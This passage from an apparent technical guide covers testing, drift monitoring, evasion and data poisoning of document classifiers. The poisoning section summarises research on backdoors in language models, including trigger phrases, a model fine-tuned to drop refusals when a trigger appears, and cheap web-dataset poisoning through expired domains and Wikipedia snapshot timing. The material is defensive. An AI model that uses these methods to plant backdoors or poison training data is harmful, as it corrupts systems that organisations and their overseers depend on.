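A test measures a classifier's errors accurately only if the test's labels are correct. Dobrovolskyi had two reviewers relabel 200 of TorchSight's test documents without seeing the benchmark's labels or the model's answers. The reviewers gave the same label to 197 of them. The model and the benchmark had disagreed on 25, and the reviewers concluded that the benchmark was wrong in 15 of these cases and the model in 10.

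After the corrections, Dobrovolskyi puts the model's accuracy at 90.8 per cent of 195 documents, which means 18 errors. The reviewers attributed only 10 errors to the model, so it would be a mistake to add 15 correct answers to its score. Perhaps the model was also wrong on some documents that the benchmark had mislabelled. The 195 documents exclude five that the reviewers found ambiguous. Arp and colleagues advise against such removals, since a classifier in use will have to classify ambiguous documents too. If all five counted as errors, accuracy would be 88.5 per cent.

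The second round of review covered only documents on which the model and the benchmark disagreed. These corrections can raise a model's score but never lower it, because nobody looks for cases where both are wrong. Relabelling a random sample blind, as the reviewers did in the first round, avoids this bias.

Labelling errors do the most harm when sensitive documents are rare. Suppose the manufacturer's staff label 10,000 random documents, find all 200 sensitive ones and wrongly mark 1 per cent of the 9,800 harmless ones as sensitive. The answer key then has 298 "sensitive" documents, of which 98 are harmless. A perfect classifier would flag only the 200 that are really sensitive, so its measured recall would be 67 per cent.

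### Machine-assisted declassification

The US State Department has used such a classifier on real classified records since 2023. Under an executive order, classified records of permanent historical value become public after 25 years unless a review exempts them. Stehle, Gersch and colleagues describe in *Automating Declassification and FOIA Requests* how the department trained a model on its reviewers' past decisions about cables. A score near 0 means a cable resembles those the reviewers released, and a score near 1 means it resembles those they withheld. The team set two thresholds. The model recommends release below 0.10 and exemption above 0.90, and people decide on everything in between.

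Jeffery Charlston, who heads the department's review division, reports the test results in an article for the American Historical Association (2023). The team trained the model on cables from 1995 and 1996 and tested it on cables from 1997 because, in real use, the model would also review cables later than those it was trained on. The model was right in 99.29 per cent of its decisions to release and 81.43 per cent of its decisions to withhold. The department deliberately accepted lower accuracy on withholding because people check every exemption.

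The model then sorted 121,536 cables from 1998. It recommended 72,891 for release and 1,427 for exemption, and left 47,218 undecided. After reviewers checked a sample, the team retrained the model, and the undecided share fell from 39 to 8 per cent. According to Stehle and colleagues, people reviewed 20 per cent of the cables in the end, and the department accepted the model's decision to release the other 80 per cent.

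In a second check, reviewers agreed with 99.5 per cent of 2,037 sampled releases. This agreement rate cannot replace recall, because the department withheld only 2 per cent of all the cables. If half a per cent of the accepted releases were wrong, they would amount to 0.4 per cent of all cables, and the process would have released about one in six of those that reviewers would have withheld. This is a rough estimate from about ten disagreements, and the reviewers may have been wrong in some of them.

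Reviewers can share the same mistake. In the same check, they agreed with only 58.1 per cent of 405 exemptions, when the team had expected 85 per cent. The team found that the reviewers had misread the declassification guidance, and the problem went away after it explained the policy again. Two reviewers with the same misunderstanding will give the same wrong label, so double labelling is better at catching carelessness and vague rules than shared mistakes.

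The State Department's *AI Pilot Results* (2024) reports an 80 per cent cut in human review, with 450,000 cables processed by June 2024. Charlston puts the labour saved at over 60 per cent, a figure that includes the data scientists' time. In Federal News Network's *Agencies look to AI, automation amid growth in digital records* (2026), an account of a panel sponsored by a software vendor, a department official expects the number of cables to grow five-fold and says staff could not keep up without the tools.

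More cables will also mean more errors. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar year 2024* (2025) reports that a panel of experts agreed that the government and the public would have to accept some error rate. The panel thought that even "six sigma" accuracy, usually taken as 3.4 errors per million, could allow thousands of errors a year across government. The State Department expects to review more than 650,000 cables a year by 2030. At six sigma, it would make about two errors a year. If it again relied on the model to release 80 per cent of the cables, and half a per cent of those releases were wrong, it would make 2,600.

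The Defense Department is taking a more cautious approach with ARLIS, a security research laboratory at the University of Maryland. The design uses a separate model for each exemption rule and highlights the passage that may fall under the rule, so a reviewer can see the reason and decide. This should make errors easier to find and correct, but it saves less labour. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) mentions that ARLIS was testing models on real data in May 2025, but gives no error rates.

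### An acceptance test for the manufacturer

The company should test a classifier on its own documents before relying on it. Results vary even within one office. Larooij and Graus note that earlier classifiers for the White House sentences had a best recall of 78 per cent on the easiest batch and 60 per cent on the hardest. The sample should cover every department and include recent files, and staff should first remove headers, stamps and folder names that reveal the label. The training set should not contain copies or earlier versions of the test documents.

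Only 20 in every 1,000 documents are sensitive, so staff checking a simple random sample would mostly read documents that are not. It is better to run the classifier first and sample flagged and unflagged documents separately. Suppose that BERT performs as projected and staff read 1,000 of the 96,400 flagged documents and 3,000 of the 903,600 others. They would find about 180 sensitive documents in the first group, which is enough for a good estimate of precision, but only about nine in the second. Nine in 3,000 is compatible with anything from 1,400 to 5,100 missed documents in the archive. Recall could therefore be as low as 77 or as high as 92 per cent, and a vendor who promised 90 per cent on such an archive would need a larger test to prove it.

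The double labelling suggested earlier for borderline documents suits the whole test sample, as long as neither labeller sees the classifier's answer. Someone who knows the policy well should also check some of the documents the labellers agree on, in case both have misread the policy. Ambiguous documents should stay in the sample.

The company should then calculate recall for each class of sensitive document. If payroll files make up 5 per cent of the sensitive documents, a classifier can miss every one of them and still have an overall recall of 95 per cent. Each figure needs a confidence interval, a range that allows for the luck of the sample. The Wilson interval, which Dobrovolskyi uses, works for small samples. For a measured share *p* of *n* documents, its 95 per cent limits are

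[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

If the classifier finds 18 of 20 payroll files, its measured recall is 90 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 70 to 97 per cent. If it finds 180 of 200, the interval narrows to between 85 and 93 per cent. Staff can get 200 payroll files directly from the payroll system, but the classifier may do better on those than on salary lists that managers have saved elsewhere.

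The last step is to compare the number of flags with the staff available. At three minutes each, 96,400 flags take 4,820 hours to review, or about three people for a year. If the company adds 1,000 documents a day with the same mix, the classifier will flag about 96 of them, adding roughly five hours' work a day. One reviewer could keep up with the new files but not clear the backlog as well. The company can hire temporary staff for the old files or start with those whose leak would do the most harm. It can also raise the threshold until reviewers can handle the queue, but it should then measure recall again and have a manager accept the additional misses in writing. If it does none of these, reviewers will fall behind or start clearing flags without reading the documents, and the company will miss sensitive files without anyone having approved the risk.

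## Keeping the classifier accurate as documents change or are disguised

A classifier's weights stay fixed after it passes its acceptance test, but the manufacturer's documents keep changing. New kinds of document, faults in the software that feeds the classifier and people who disguise files can all lower its recall without producing an error message.

### Accidental causes

After a merger, the acquired firm's drawings may give sizes in inches where the training examples used millimetres, and its payroll files may have different column names. NSA points out that a merger can also cause false alarms, because a model trained on the old organisation may flag new colleagues' ways of using data as a security threat. Sometimes the right label changes even though the text stays the same. For example, the memo about Project Heron may stop being confidential once the company announces the purchase.

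Software faults are harder to notice. If a new conversion program turns scanned drawings into empty text files, the classifier in the earlier worked example finds none of its known words in them. Each file gets only the starting value of −1, which gives a score of 0.27, and the classifier passes it as harmless. Truncation has a similar effect. If a new template puts two pages of legal notices at the front of every report, a model that reads only the first 256 word pieces classifies each report by those notices alone.

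The company can guard against both faults by having a person review files with almost no extracted text, and by splitting long files into parts, scoring each part and using the highest score. However, splitting causes more false alarms. If a classifier wrongly flags 2 per cent of harmless parts, and its errors are independent, it will flag about 18 per cent of harmless documents that have ten parts.

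A monitoring program can fail to distinguish changed documents from broken software. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music service. Recorded listening may fall because customers listen less, or because a faulty database join enters zeros for customers who are still as active as before. The researchers tested two ways of estimating the model's F1 score without new labels. A method that assumes the customers have changed was off by 0.01 when they had and by 0.16 after a failed join. A method that assumes a recording fault was off by 0.05 after the failed join and by 0.41 when the customers had changed.

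The remedies differ too, since new customers may require retraining the classifier, while a failed join may require a repair. The manufacturer could tell the two apart by running fifty stored documents through the whole system every night, because a change in their scores would mean the fault is in the software.

### The population stability index

Data drift is a change over time in the data a model receives, which makes it less accurate. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI), which compares each class's share of the documents in training, *p*, with its share in use, *q*:

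PSI = sum over all classes of (*q* − *p*) × ln(*q*/*p*)

| Class | Share in training | Share in use | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 50% | 40% | 0.022 |
| Reports | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Drawings | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.063 |

By convention, a PSI below 0.1 means little change and a PSI of 0.25 or more means action is needed. The PSI here is below 0.1, even though the share of drawings has grown by half.

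Ba (2026) explains in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* that these limits have no statistical basis, because the PSI that chance alone produces depends on the number of classes and documents. A calibrated test multiplies the PSI by *nm*/(*n* + *m*), where *n* and *m* are the sizes of the two samples. With three classes, it raises an alarm when the result exceeds 5.991, which happens by chance about 5 per cent of the time. With 100 documents in each sample, the result in the example is 3.1, so the change could be chance. With 1,000 in each, it is 31, which is clear evidence of drift that the customary limit would miss. The customary limit can also be too strict. With ten classes and 100 documents in each sample, the calibrated test raises an alarm only above a PSI of 0.338, so a PSI of 0.1 is not evidence of drift.

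In very large samples, the calibrated test will detect changes too small to matter, so the company still has to decide how much change is worth investigating. The PSI is undefined if a class is empty in one of the samples, which happens when a new document type appears. Ba recommends a related measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, when some classes are small.

### Why recall needs fresh labels

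In use, the shares in the PSI come from the classifier's own predictions, so the index does not measure whether those predictions are right. To measure recall, someone has to read documents and find out which ones are sensitive. For example, the message "Heron is on for Friday" could refer to a takeover at one company and a birdwatching trip at another. The classifier would give the message the same score at both companies, but letting it through would be a mistake only at the first.

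Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, study classifiers that return a set of plausible classes. They prove that if the relation between content and label may have changed in any way, a labelled sample of the new data can show how to keep such a classifier both reliable and useful for every class, but even unlimited unlabelled data cannot.

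The number of sensitive documents needed to estimate recall is

*n* = *z*² × *r*(1 − *r*) / *d*²

where *r* is the expected recall, *d* the margin of error and *z* = 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. For a margin of 5 percentage points and the most cautious assumption, *r* = 0.5, this gives 385. At a base rate of 2 per cent, staff would have to read about 19,250 random documents to find that many, which takes 960 hours at three minutes each. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), a paper on searching large document collections, gives 38,500 for a base rate of 1 per cent. If the company trusts an earlier estimate of 90 per cent recall, it needs only 139 sensitive documents, or about 6,950 random ones.

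*The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) criticises vendors who imply that a total of 385 random documents is enough. In the manufacturer's archive, a sample of that size would contain about eight sensitive documents. Sampling flagged and unflagged documents separately, as in the acceptance test, saves work. But *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) warns that people who evaluate their own system by a single estimate have an incentive to take small samples, which are less likely to include a missed document.

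A smaller regular sample can still reveal a serious failure. The manufacturer adds about 30,000 documents a month. Staff could read 3,000 of those that the classifier did not flag, which would take 150 hours a month. They should find about nine sensitive documents if recall is still 87 per cent, and about 26 if it has fallen to 60 per cent.

### Evasion

Evasion means altering an input so that a trained model misclassifies it. A classifier has a decision boundary, where the score equals the threshold, and an item near the boundary needs only a small change to cross it. In the earlier example, the newsletter template moved a design note across the boundary, although all the technical content remained. A dishonest engineer could do the same deliberately. Larger models have more complicated boundaries, but they too learn which features accompanied a label in training, and those features can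 change while the secret stays in the file.

Chiuseni, Bahizire and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness in Smishing Detection*, measured how disguising messages affected five models that detect fraudulent texts. The dataset had 27,037 messages in English and Swahili, 356 of them malicious. They used a language model to disguise characters, change the spacing or switch words into the other language, at three levels of intensity.

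A random forest using TF-IDF word counts had an F1 score of 0.94 on clean messages and 0.04 under the heaviest character disguise. The transformer mBERT also began at 0.94 but fell only to 0.80. An altered word is unknown to a word-count model, while a transformer splits it into pieces, some of which it can still use. Heavy changes to spacing lowered mBERT's score more, to 0.64. The mildest changes lowered every model's score by less than 6 per cent, so a company that tests only mild disguises will overestimate its classifier's safety.

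The researchers aimed their attacks on the transformers at the words they estimated were most influential, because untargeted attacks had reduced the performance of these models by less than 3 per cent. The transformers' advantage therefore doesn't come from an easier test. The test set had only about 71 malicious messages, too few to rank the two transformers, but the gap between mBERT and the random forest is far too large to be chance. Two models with the same score on unaltered messages can perform very differently when the messages are disguised.

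### Testing the slow-or-abrupt rule

NSA's rule is that gradual change points to drift and abrupt change to an attack, because drift usually begins with small losses of accuracy, while attackers often want a large effect quickly. The rule may help with a crude attack on the whole model, but accidents can also be abrupt, and careful attackers can avoid sudden change.

An attacker can avoid detection by moving slowly. An engineer who disguises one drawing a week changes about one document in 7,000, which is too few to show up in any measure of the whole stream. An attacker can also wait for a real change, such as a merger, so that the disguised documents seem to be part of it. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) describes this possibility for attacks on models that keep learning from new data. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*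 (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) shows that data can also drift in patterns that common detectors miss.

The rule also misses attacks on a single class. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) explains that attackers change only their own malicious items and adapt them to the model in use. Suppose the classifier normally labels 0.5 per cent of documents as design records, and somebody alters the design department's template so that the classifier misses half of them. The PSI for "design record" against "everything else" is then 0.0017, far below the usual limit. With a large reference sample, the calibrated test would typically raise an alarm after about 2,200 new documents, or just over two days. The company should run a calibrated test for each important class and accept that some alarms will be due to chance.

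The speed of change is at best a hint about where to look first, and individual files give better evidence. For example, if the DLP software blocks a drawing and the same employee then sends a slightly altered copy that passes, somebody should compare the two versions, even if every drift measure is normal.

### What the remedies cost and achieve

**Input normalisation**, the remedy that needs the fewest resources, converts text to a standard form before classification, for example by replacing disguised characters with ordinary ones. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), a study of detectors for AI-written text, found that this cleaning restored 97 per cent of documents exactly after one type of character disguise. It also cut the share of human authors whom one detector wrongly flagged under this disguise from 98.5 to 1 per cent. *Baszta* (2026) tested a Polish safety classifier on 520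 prompts and found that normalisation cut the share of predictions changed by six disguises from 8.7 to 3.0 per cent, but the test did not include attackers who adapt to the defence.

Normalisation can also do harm. In the first study, replacing a broader list of characters made four of nine detectors falsely flag undisguised text more often. Engineering documents contain many legitimate Greek letters, so the manufacturer should test its list on real drawings and clean only the copy that the classifier reads. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) adds that text should be cleaned when the model is in use but not in the training set, because cleaning there removes disguised examples that the model could learn from. Normalisation doesn't help against rewording. NIST (2026) includes input validation and continuous monitoring among the proposed controls in a draft outline for predictive AI.

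**Human review** of uncertain cases catches documents near the threshold, but a well-disguised file may score far below it, so reviewers can also check the documents that differ most from the training data. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) simulated analysts who check the 500 most unusual of the 4,103 or 6,212 programs in a month. An attacker then has to fool the classifier and also keep the program out of those 500. With one drift detector, heavier disguise eventually made attacks less successful, because the altered programs looked unlike anything in the training data. A second detector, which measures distance from a decision boundary, could rate such programs as normal. Checking the same share of the manufacturer's new documents would take roughly 120 to 180 hours a month.

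**Adversarial training** adds disguised examples, with their correct labels, to the training set. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) tested it on a Windows malware detector in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* They updated the detector each month with 500 labelled new samples, then tested it on the following month's malware. They used two attacks. In the first, the attacker knows the whole model and slightly changes the numbers that represent a program. In the second, the attacker sees only the detector's score and edits the program itself without breaking it. The table gives average results, using the stronger version of the first attack.

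| Disguised examples in training | Success of changed numbers | Success of edited programs | Malware detected without an attack | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 13% | 70% | 1× |
| Numbers, small changes | 76% | 14% | 67% | 3.8× |
| Numbers, larger changes | 12% | 10% | 58% | about 3.8× |
| Edited programs, new samples only | 100% | 5% | 70% | 3.2× |
| Edited programs, old and new samples | 100% | 3% | 31% | 76.8× |

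Training on one attack gave little or no protection against the other. In the last row, the detector loses more than half its ordinary detections to stop two percentage points more of the attacks, which is a poor trade-off. The choice of model mattered more than the training. The same editing attack succeeded over 90 per cent of the time against a different detector, compared with 13 per cent against this one before any adversarial training.

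**Using several different detectors** could catch attacks that one alone would miss. Li and colleagues propose training one detector against each kind of attack and flagging anything that at least one of them flags, but they have not tested this. Combining detectors this way also produces more false alarms. On the manufacturer's archive, flagging everything that either BERT or logistic regression flags would produce between 136,000 and 215,000 false alarms, compared with 79,000 for BERT alone.

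Regular retraining on newly labelled documents is still the main remedy for drift, but it can undo adversarial training. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) found that updating hardened Android malware detectors with new labelled samples restored their accuracy but made them easier to evade. A method that combined the updates with adversarial training preserved both accuracy and resistance to evasion. After each retraining, the manufacturer should therefore test the classifier on a fixed set of disguised documents as well as on recent ordinary ones.

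## Protecting training data and models from tampering

Retraining keeps the manufacturer's classifier up to date but also exposes it to data poisoning, because anyone who can add or relabel training documents can change how it behaves. Disguising a drawing gets only that drawing past the classifier, whereas an engineer who poisons the training set can make the classifier miss a whole group of drawings, including ones that colleagues have yet to make.

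### What poisoning changes

In the earlier worked example, training gave "tolerance" a weight of 1.5 and "alloy" a weight of 1.0, with a starting value of −1. A note containing both words scored 0.82, and the program flags anything above 0.5. False labels in the training set produce different weights.

An attacker who mislabels documents at random causes general degradation, which weakens the link between words and classes everywhere. In the example, this might halve both weights. In targeted misclassification, the attacker mislabels only one kind of document. Marking turbine designs as harmless could give the word "turbine" a weight of −3. A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, a feature that the attacker has chosen. If the attacker types the code "ZK7" into the footers of some design records and labels those records harmless, "ZK7" gets a weight of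 −4. The attacker can then add the code to any drawing they want the classifier to miss.

| Training data | Score of an ordinary design note | Score of a turbine design note | Score of a design note with "ZK7" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Random wrong labels | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Turbine designs labelled harmless | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Records with "ZK7" labelled harmless | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.08 |

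A test on a random sample should reveal the general degradation. With halved weights, the score of a note that contains "tolerance" but not "alloy" drops from 0.62 to 0.44, and the program misses it. The test will probably not reveal the turbine attack unless staff calculate recall for turbine designs separately. It cannot reveal the backdoor, because no test document contains "ZK7".

Someone reading through this small model's weights might notice that a meaningless code has a strangely large weight. Such an inspection doesn't work for BERT, because many of its roughly 110 million weights contribute to the effect of a single word.

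### Poisoning through users' corrections

Many labelling tools let staff report a wrong label, and a company can use these reports as new training examples. An attacker can then corrupt the training data by submitting false reports, without access to the training system. Suppose the manufacturer's staff submit 400 corrections a month, 60 of them about turbine drawings. If 40 of those 60 come from one engineer who reports correctly flagged drawings as false alarms, only 10 per cent of all corrections are false, but two-thirds of those about turbine drawings are. In the Cloudflare design described earlier, which compares each match with similar ones that staff have reported, false reports could take effect without retraining.

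Honest employees can do the same damage. If a label encrypts a file and a supplier can't open it, the employee who sent it has a reason to report the label as wrong.

Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, describe an insider who uses clinicians' feedback to bias a model's advice on medication. They estimate that a hospital would take 6 to 12 months to notice, because the errors would look like ordinary clinical variation. The scenario is hypothetical, and nobody has measured the delay. The manufacturer would still face a similar problem, because a slow rise in missed turbine drawings looks like drift.

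The NSA's joint guidance on AI data security, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) also published, advises protecting user feedback as strictly as training data and retesting the model whenever new feedback is added. The manufacturer could require a second person to confirm each correction before it is used, and limit how many corrections each employee can contribute. Corrections that lower a file's label need the closest check because they can cause leaks, while false corrections that raise labels would lock staff out of harmless files.

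### Poisoned web data

The manufacturer's models also depend on data it has never seen, because their developers first trained them on large public collections. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed two ways for an outsider to get false data into such collections.

Split-view poisoning exploits datasets that consist of web addresses and captions. Their publishers often don't distribute the images, for reasons of cost, privacy and copyright. The publisher sees one image at an address, but someone who downloads the dataset a year later may get another. If a domain name has expired, whoever buys it controls what appears at its addresses.

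Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. The joint guidance repeats the $60 figure and says about $1,000 is enough for effective poisoning in many cases. Both figures come from the 2023 research and depend on domain prices and which addresses had expired at that time.

To find out what such control could achieve, the researchers replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025 per cent of the dataset. They chose images whose captions suited the attack and whose domains cost no more than $1,000 in total. A model trained on this copy misclassified the targeted image in 60 per cent of cases. The experiment shows that a small purchase could be enough, but it used only one type of image model. The researchers also looked for signs that somebody had already carried out such an attack and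 found none. One domain fitted the pattern, but its new owner was only showing advertisements.

Frontrunning poisoning exploits the timing of snapshots. Wikipedia's editors often undo vandalism within minutes, but training sets use snapshots that Wikipedia takes twice a month. The snapshot program goes through the articles in a fixed order, so an attacker can usually predict to within about 30 minutes when it will reach a given page. A false edit made just before then stays in the snapshot even if an editor soon removes it from the live page.

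Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison up to 6.5 per cent of the English Wikipedia in this way, a figure that the joint guidance also gives. They based the estimate on records of past edits and made no edits themselves. They add that a real attacker would probably poison much less, because Wikipedia limits editing and bans abusive users. The median estimate for the other language editions they studied was 8.2 per cent.

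Both attacks could also happen inside the manufacturer. Suppose staff label documents through links in March and the training program fetches the files in June. Anyone who edits a file in between can change its text without changing its label. If the program copies the company wiki on the first of each month, an employee can alter a page the evening before and restore it the next day. Both attacks require only ordinary editing permission.

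### Can clean data outnumber the poison?

If only a few training examples are poisoned, the joint guidance recommends adding clean data to "outnumber" them so that the model "forgets" them. This makes sense for random labelling errors, which largely cancel out in a big training set, but later experiments contradict it for backdoors.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The researchers came from the AI company Anthropic, the British government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

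Models of every size tested learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when their training data included 250 poisoned documents, but 100 were too few. For the largest models, which trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the training data. The attack's success therefore depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training set.

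The manufacturer fine-tunes existing models, and Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the request contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the backdoor. Clean data helped somewhat when the model saw it after the poisoned data. In a separate test, further training on clean text alone gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

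These experiments used simple behaviours that are easy to measure, so they don't show how many documents a subtler backdoor would need, such as one that makes an agent misuse a tool. The researchers also didn't test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

False information in training data can also do harm without a trigger. In a January 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, Alber, Yang and colleagues planted medical falsehoods in a popular training dataset (summarised in AHRQ PSNet, *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, 2025). *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) reports that replacing 0.001 per cent of the data raised harmful answers by 4.8 per cent, while scores on standard tests stayed the same. The study simulated an attack,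 so it is not evidence that anyone has poisoned a medical model in use. It also gives the amount of poisoned text as a share of the data, which alone cannot show whether more clean text would have diluted the effect.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues reported in *Homeopathic Learning* (November 2026) that clean data can even strengthen a backdoor. They instructed the language model Qwen3-8B to answer in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. Its answers contained only numbers. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, and it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, the fine-tuned copy answered in German 72 per cent of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned another name.

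Their explanation is that the name and the task always occur together in the poisoned lists, so training links German to the task of continuing lists. The clean lists show the same task without any influence from German, which leaves the name as the better predictor. A simple regression model gives the share of the behaviour that the copy learns:

*L* = 1 / [1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* × *n*_c)]

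Here *n*ₚ and *n*_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* measures how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* represent how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the researchers' illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give *L* = 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same kind raises *L* to 0.76, while adding unrelated ones instead (*q* = 0) leaves it at 0.03. Clarke and colleagues treat the formula as a hypothesis because it doesn't explain why enough poisoned examples sometimes work on their own.

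Another of their experiments is closer to the manufacturer's case because it used a classifier. They added a white patch to 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. After training, the network classified 9.8 per cent of patched images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7, although none of the poisoned images showed those digits. When they added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch, the share rose to 60.5 per cent. When they instead added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, it fell to 6.2 per cent.

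The patch almost always worked on the digits 0 to 4, with or without the clean images, so the poison was harmful on its own here. The clean images extended the backdoor to other digits. If documents behaved the same way, an attacker who put "ZK7" into mislabelled turbine drawings might also get payroll files past the classifier, and a large set of correctly labelled turbine drawings would make this more likely. Nobody has tested this on a document classifier.

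Clarke and colleagues used two small language models and one small image network, with poison they made themselves, and they cite earlier work in which clean data did weaken an attack. Their findings are consistent with those of Souly and colleagues, whose fine-tuning sets already contained equal numbers of poisoned examples and harmful questions that lacked the trigger and were refused. More clean data may help, do nothing or make matters worse, depending on the attack, so the manufacturer cannot rely on it to remove a backdoor.

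### Approving sources and hashing at collection

The first defence is to decide which systems may supply training documents and who can edit the files in them. A folder that every employee can change is a poor source of training examples. For outside data, the joint guidance suggests requiring a certificate that the data contains no known compromised material, though this would not rule out undiscovered poisoned data. The guidance advises organisations that lack the resources to check web-crawled data not to use it for now.

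The next step is to record a cryptographic hash of each document when staff label it. The SHA-256 hash function turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters, and even a tiny change to the file gives a completely different string. The hash of "hello world" begins with b94d27b9, and that of "Hello World" with a591a6d4. Nobody knows a practical way to create two files with the same SHA-256 hash. If the training program recalculates the hashes in June, it will detect any file that has changed since March.

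Hash checks can also reject a lot of good data. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues checked the web addresses listed in a 2018 image dataset. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Many of the others may only have been resized or saved in another format, but a hash check would discard them all. The manufacturer can avoid this by storing a protected copy of each document as it was when staff labelled it.

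Hashing doesn't stop frontrunning, because the false edit is already in the file when the program calculates the hash. A delay works better. Carlini and colleagues estimate that if Wikipedia waited a day instead of five minutes before finalising its copy, editors would catch 90 per cent of vandalism, up from 50 per cent. The manufacturer could train only on versions of wiki pages that have stood unchanged for a week.

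### Signing a dataset

A hash is little use if the attacker can replace it along with the file. A digital signature prevents this. The person who signs has a private key, which must stay secret, and a matching public key that anyone can use to check the signature. Suppose the manufacturer's data steward approves version 7 of a training set with 12,000 labelled documents:

1. The steward's software calculates the SHA-256 hash of the whole dataset file.
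2. It writes a short record with the hash, the version number, the date and the sources of the documents.
3. It signs the record with the steward's private key.
4. Before training, the training program recalculates the file's hash, compares it with the record and checks the signature with the public key.

If an engineer changes one label from Confidential to Public, the data's hash no longer matches the one in the record. If the engineer also replaces the recorded hash, the signature check fails. The joint guidance recommends that whoever revises the data sign the new version, which makes that person accountable for the change.

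A valid signature proves that somebody with the steward's key signed exactly this record, but not that the labels are correct. If 40 false corrections entered the file before the steward signed it, every signature check will still succeed. A thief with the private key can also produce valid signatures. Old versions keep their valid signatures, so an attacker could replace version 7 with version 5. The training program must therefore check that it has the version approved for the current run.

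The guidance recommends signature standards designed to resist quantum computers, which could one day forge the signatures now in common use. AI is already affecting the choice of such schemes. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that researchers using its model Claude Mythos Preview found an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a candidate for a future standard. The attack affected no systems in use. HAWK's designers then withdrew the scheme from NIST's selection process (Wetmore, *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*, 2026).

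NIST had not finished evaluating HAWK, but it has finished evaluating the standards it has published. The manufacturer should therefore use a published standard rather than a candidate scheme.

The guidance cites two signature standards, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA. ML-DSA, like HAWK, relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, while SLH-DSA relies on hash functions. SLH-DSA signatures take up several kilobytes, which doesn't matter to a company that signs a few datasets a month. The company should record which scheme it used for each signature, so that it can sign the datasets again if researchers find a serious weakness in that scheme.

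### Provenance records and screening

Provenance is the recorded origin and history of a dataset or model. In an append-only provenance record, staff can add entries but cannot change old ones. The software can enforce this by including the previous entry's hash in each new entry, so that any change to an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. An administrator with full control could rebuild the whole chain, so someone else should keep a copy of the latest hash.

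The joint guidance says that each lasting change to a data item should be added to the record as a new entry. If the database fails its certificate check before a training run, the company should stop the run and audit the data. After an attack, the record also shows which models were trained on a poisoned file. The record should contain hashes and descriptions instead of the documents themselves, because the company may later have to delete a payroll file that entered the training set by mistake.

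To screen data for suspicious items, the guidance recommends searching for statistical outliers and removing duplicates. The manufacturer could also look for nearly identical documents with different labels. That would expose a mislabelled turbine drawing if an earlier revision was labelled correctly, but not a mislabelled drawing that resembles no other. Harmful training data can pass screening, partly because an example's effect can depend on the rest of the training set, as Clarke and colleagues found.

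They suggest removing features that identify an example's source, such as distinctive templates, before combining data from several sources, but they have not tested this. If the manufacturer stripped footers from the training documents and from every document it later classified, it would delete "ZK7" from both, but an attacker could still put a trigger in the body of the text.

### Checking the model file

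A company that downloads a model needs to know that the file is the one its developer released. The developer can sign a hash of the model's weights, as with a dataset, and the company can check the signature after the download and each time it loads the model. The check fails if somebody has replaced the file on the download site or on the company's own server.

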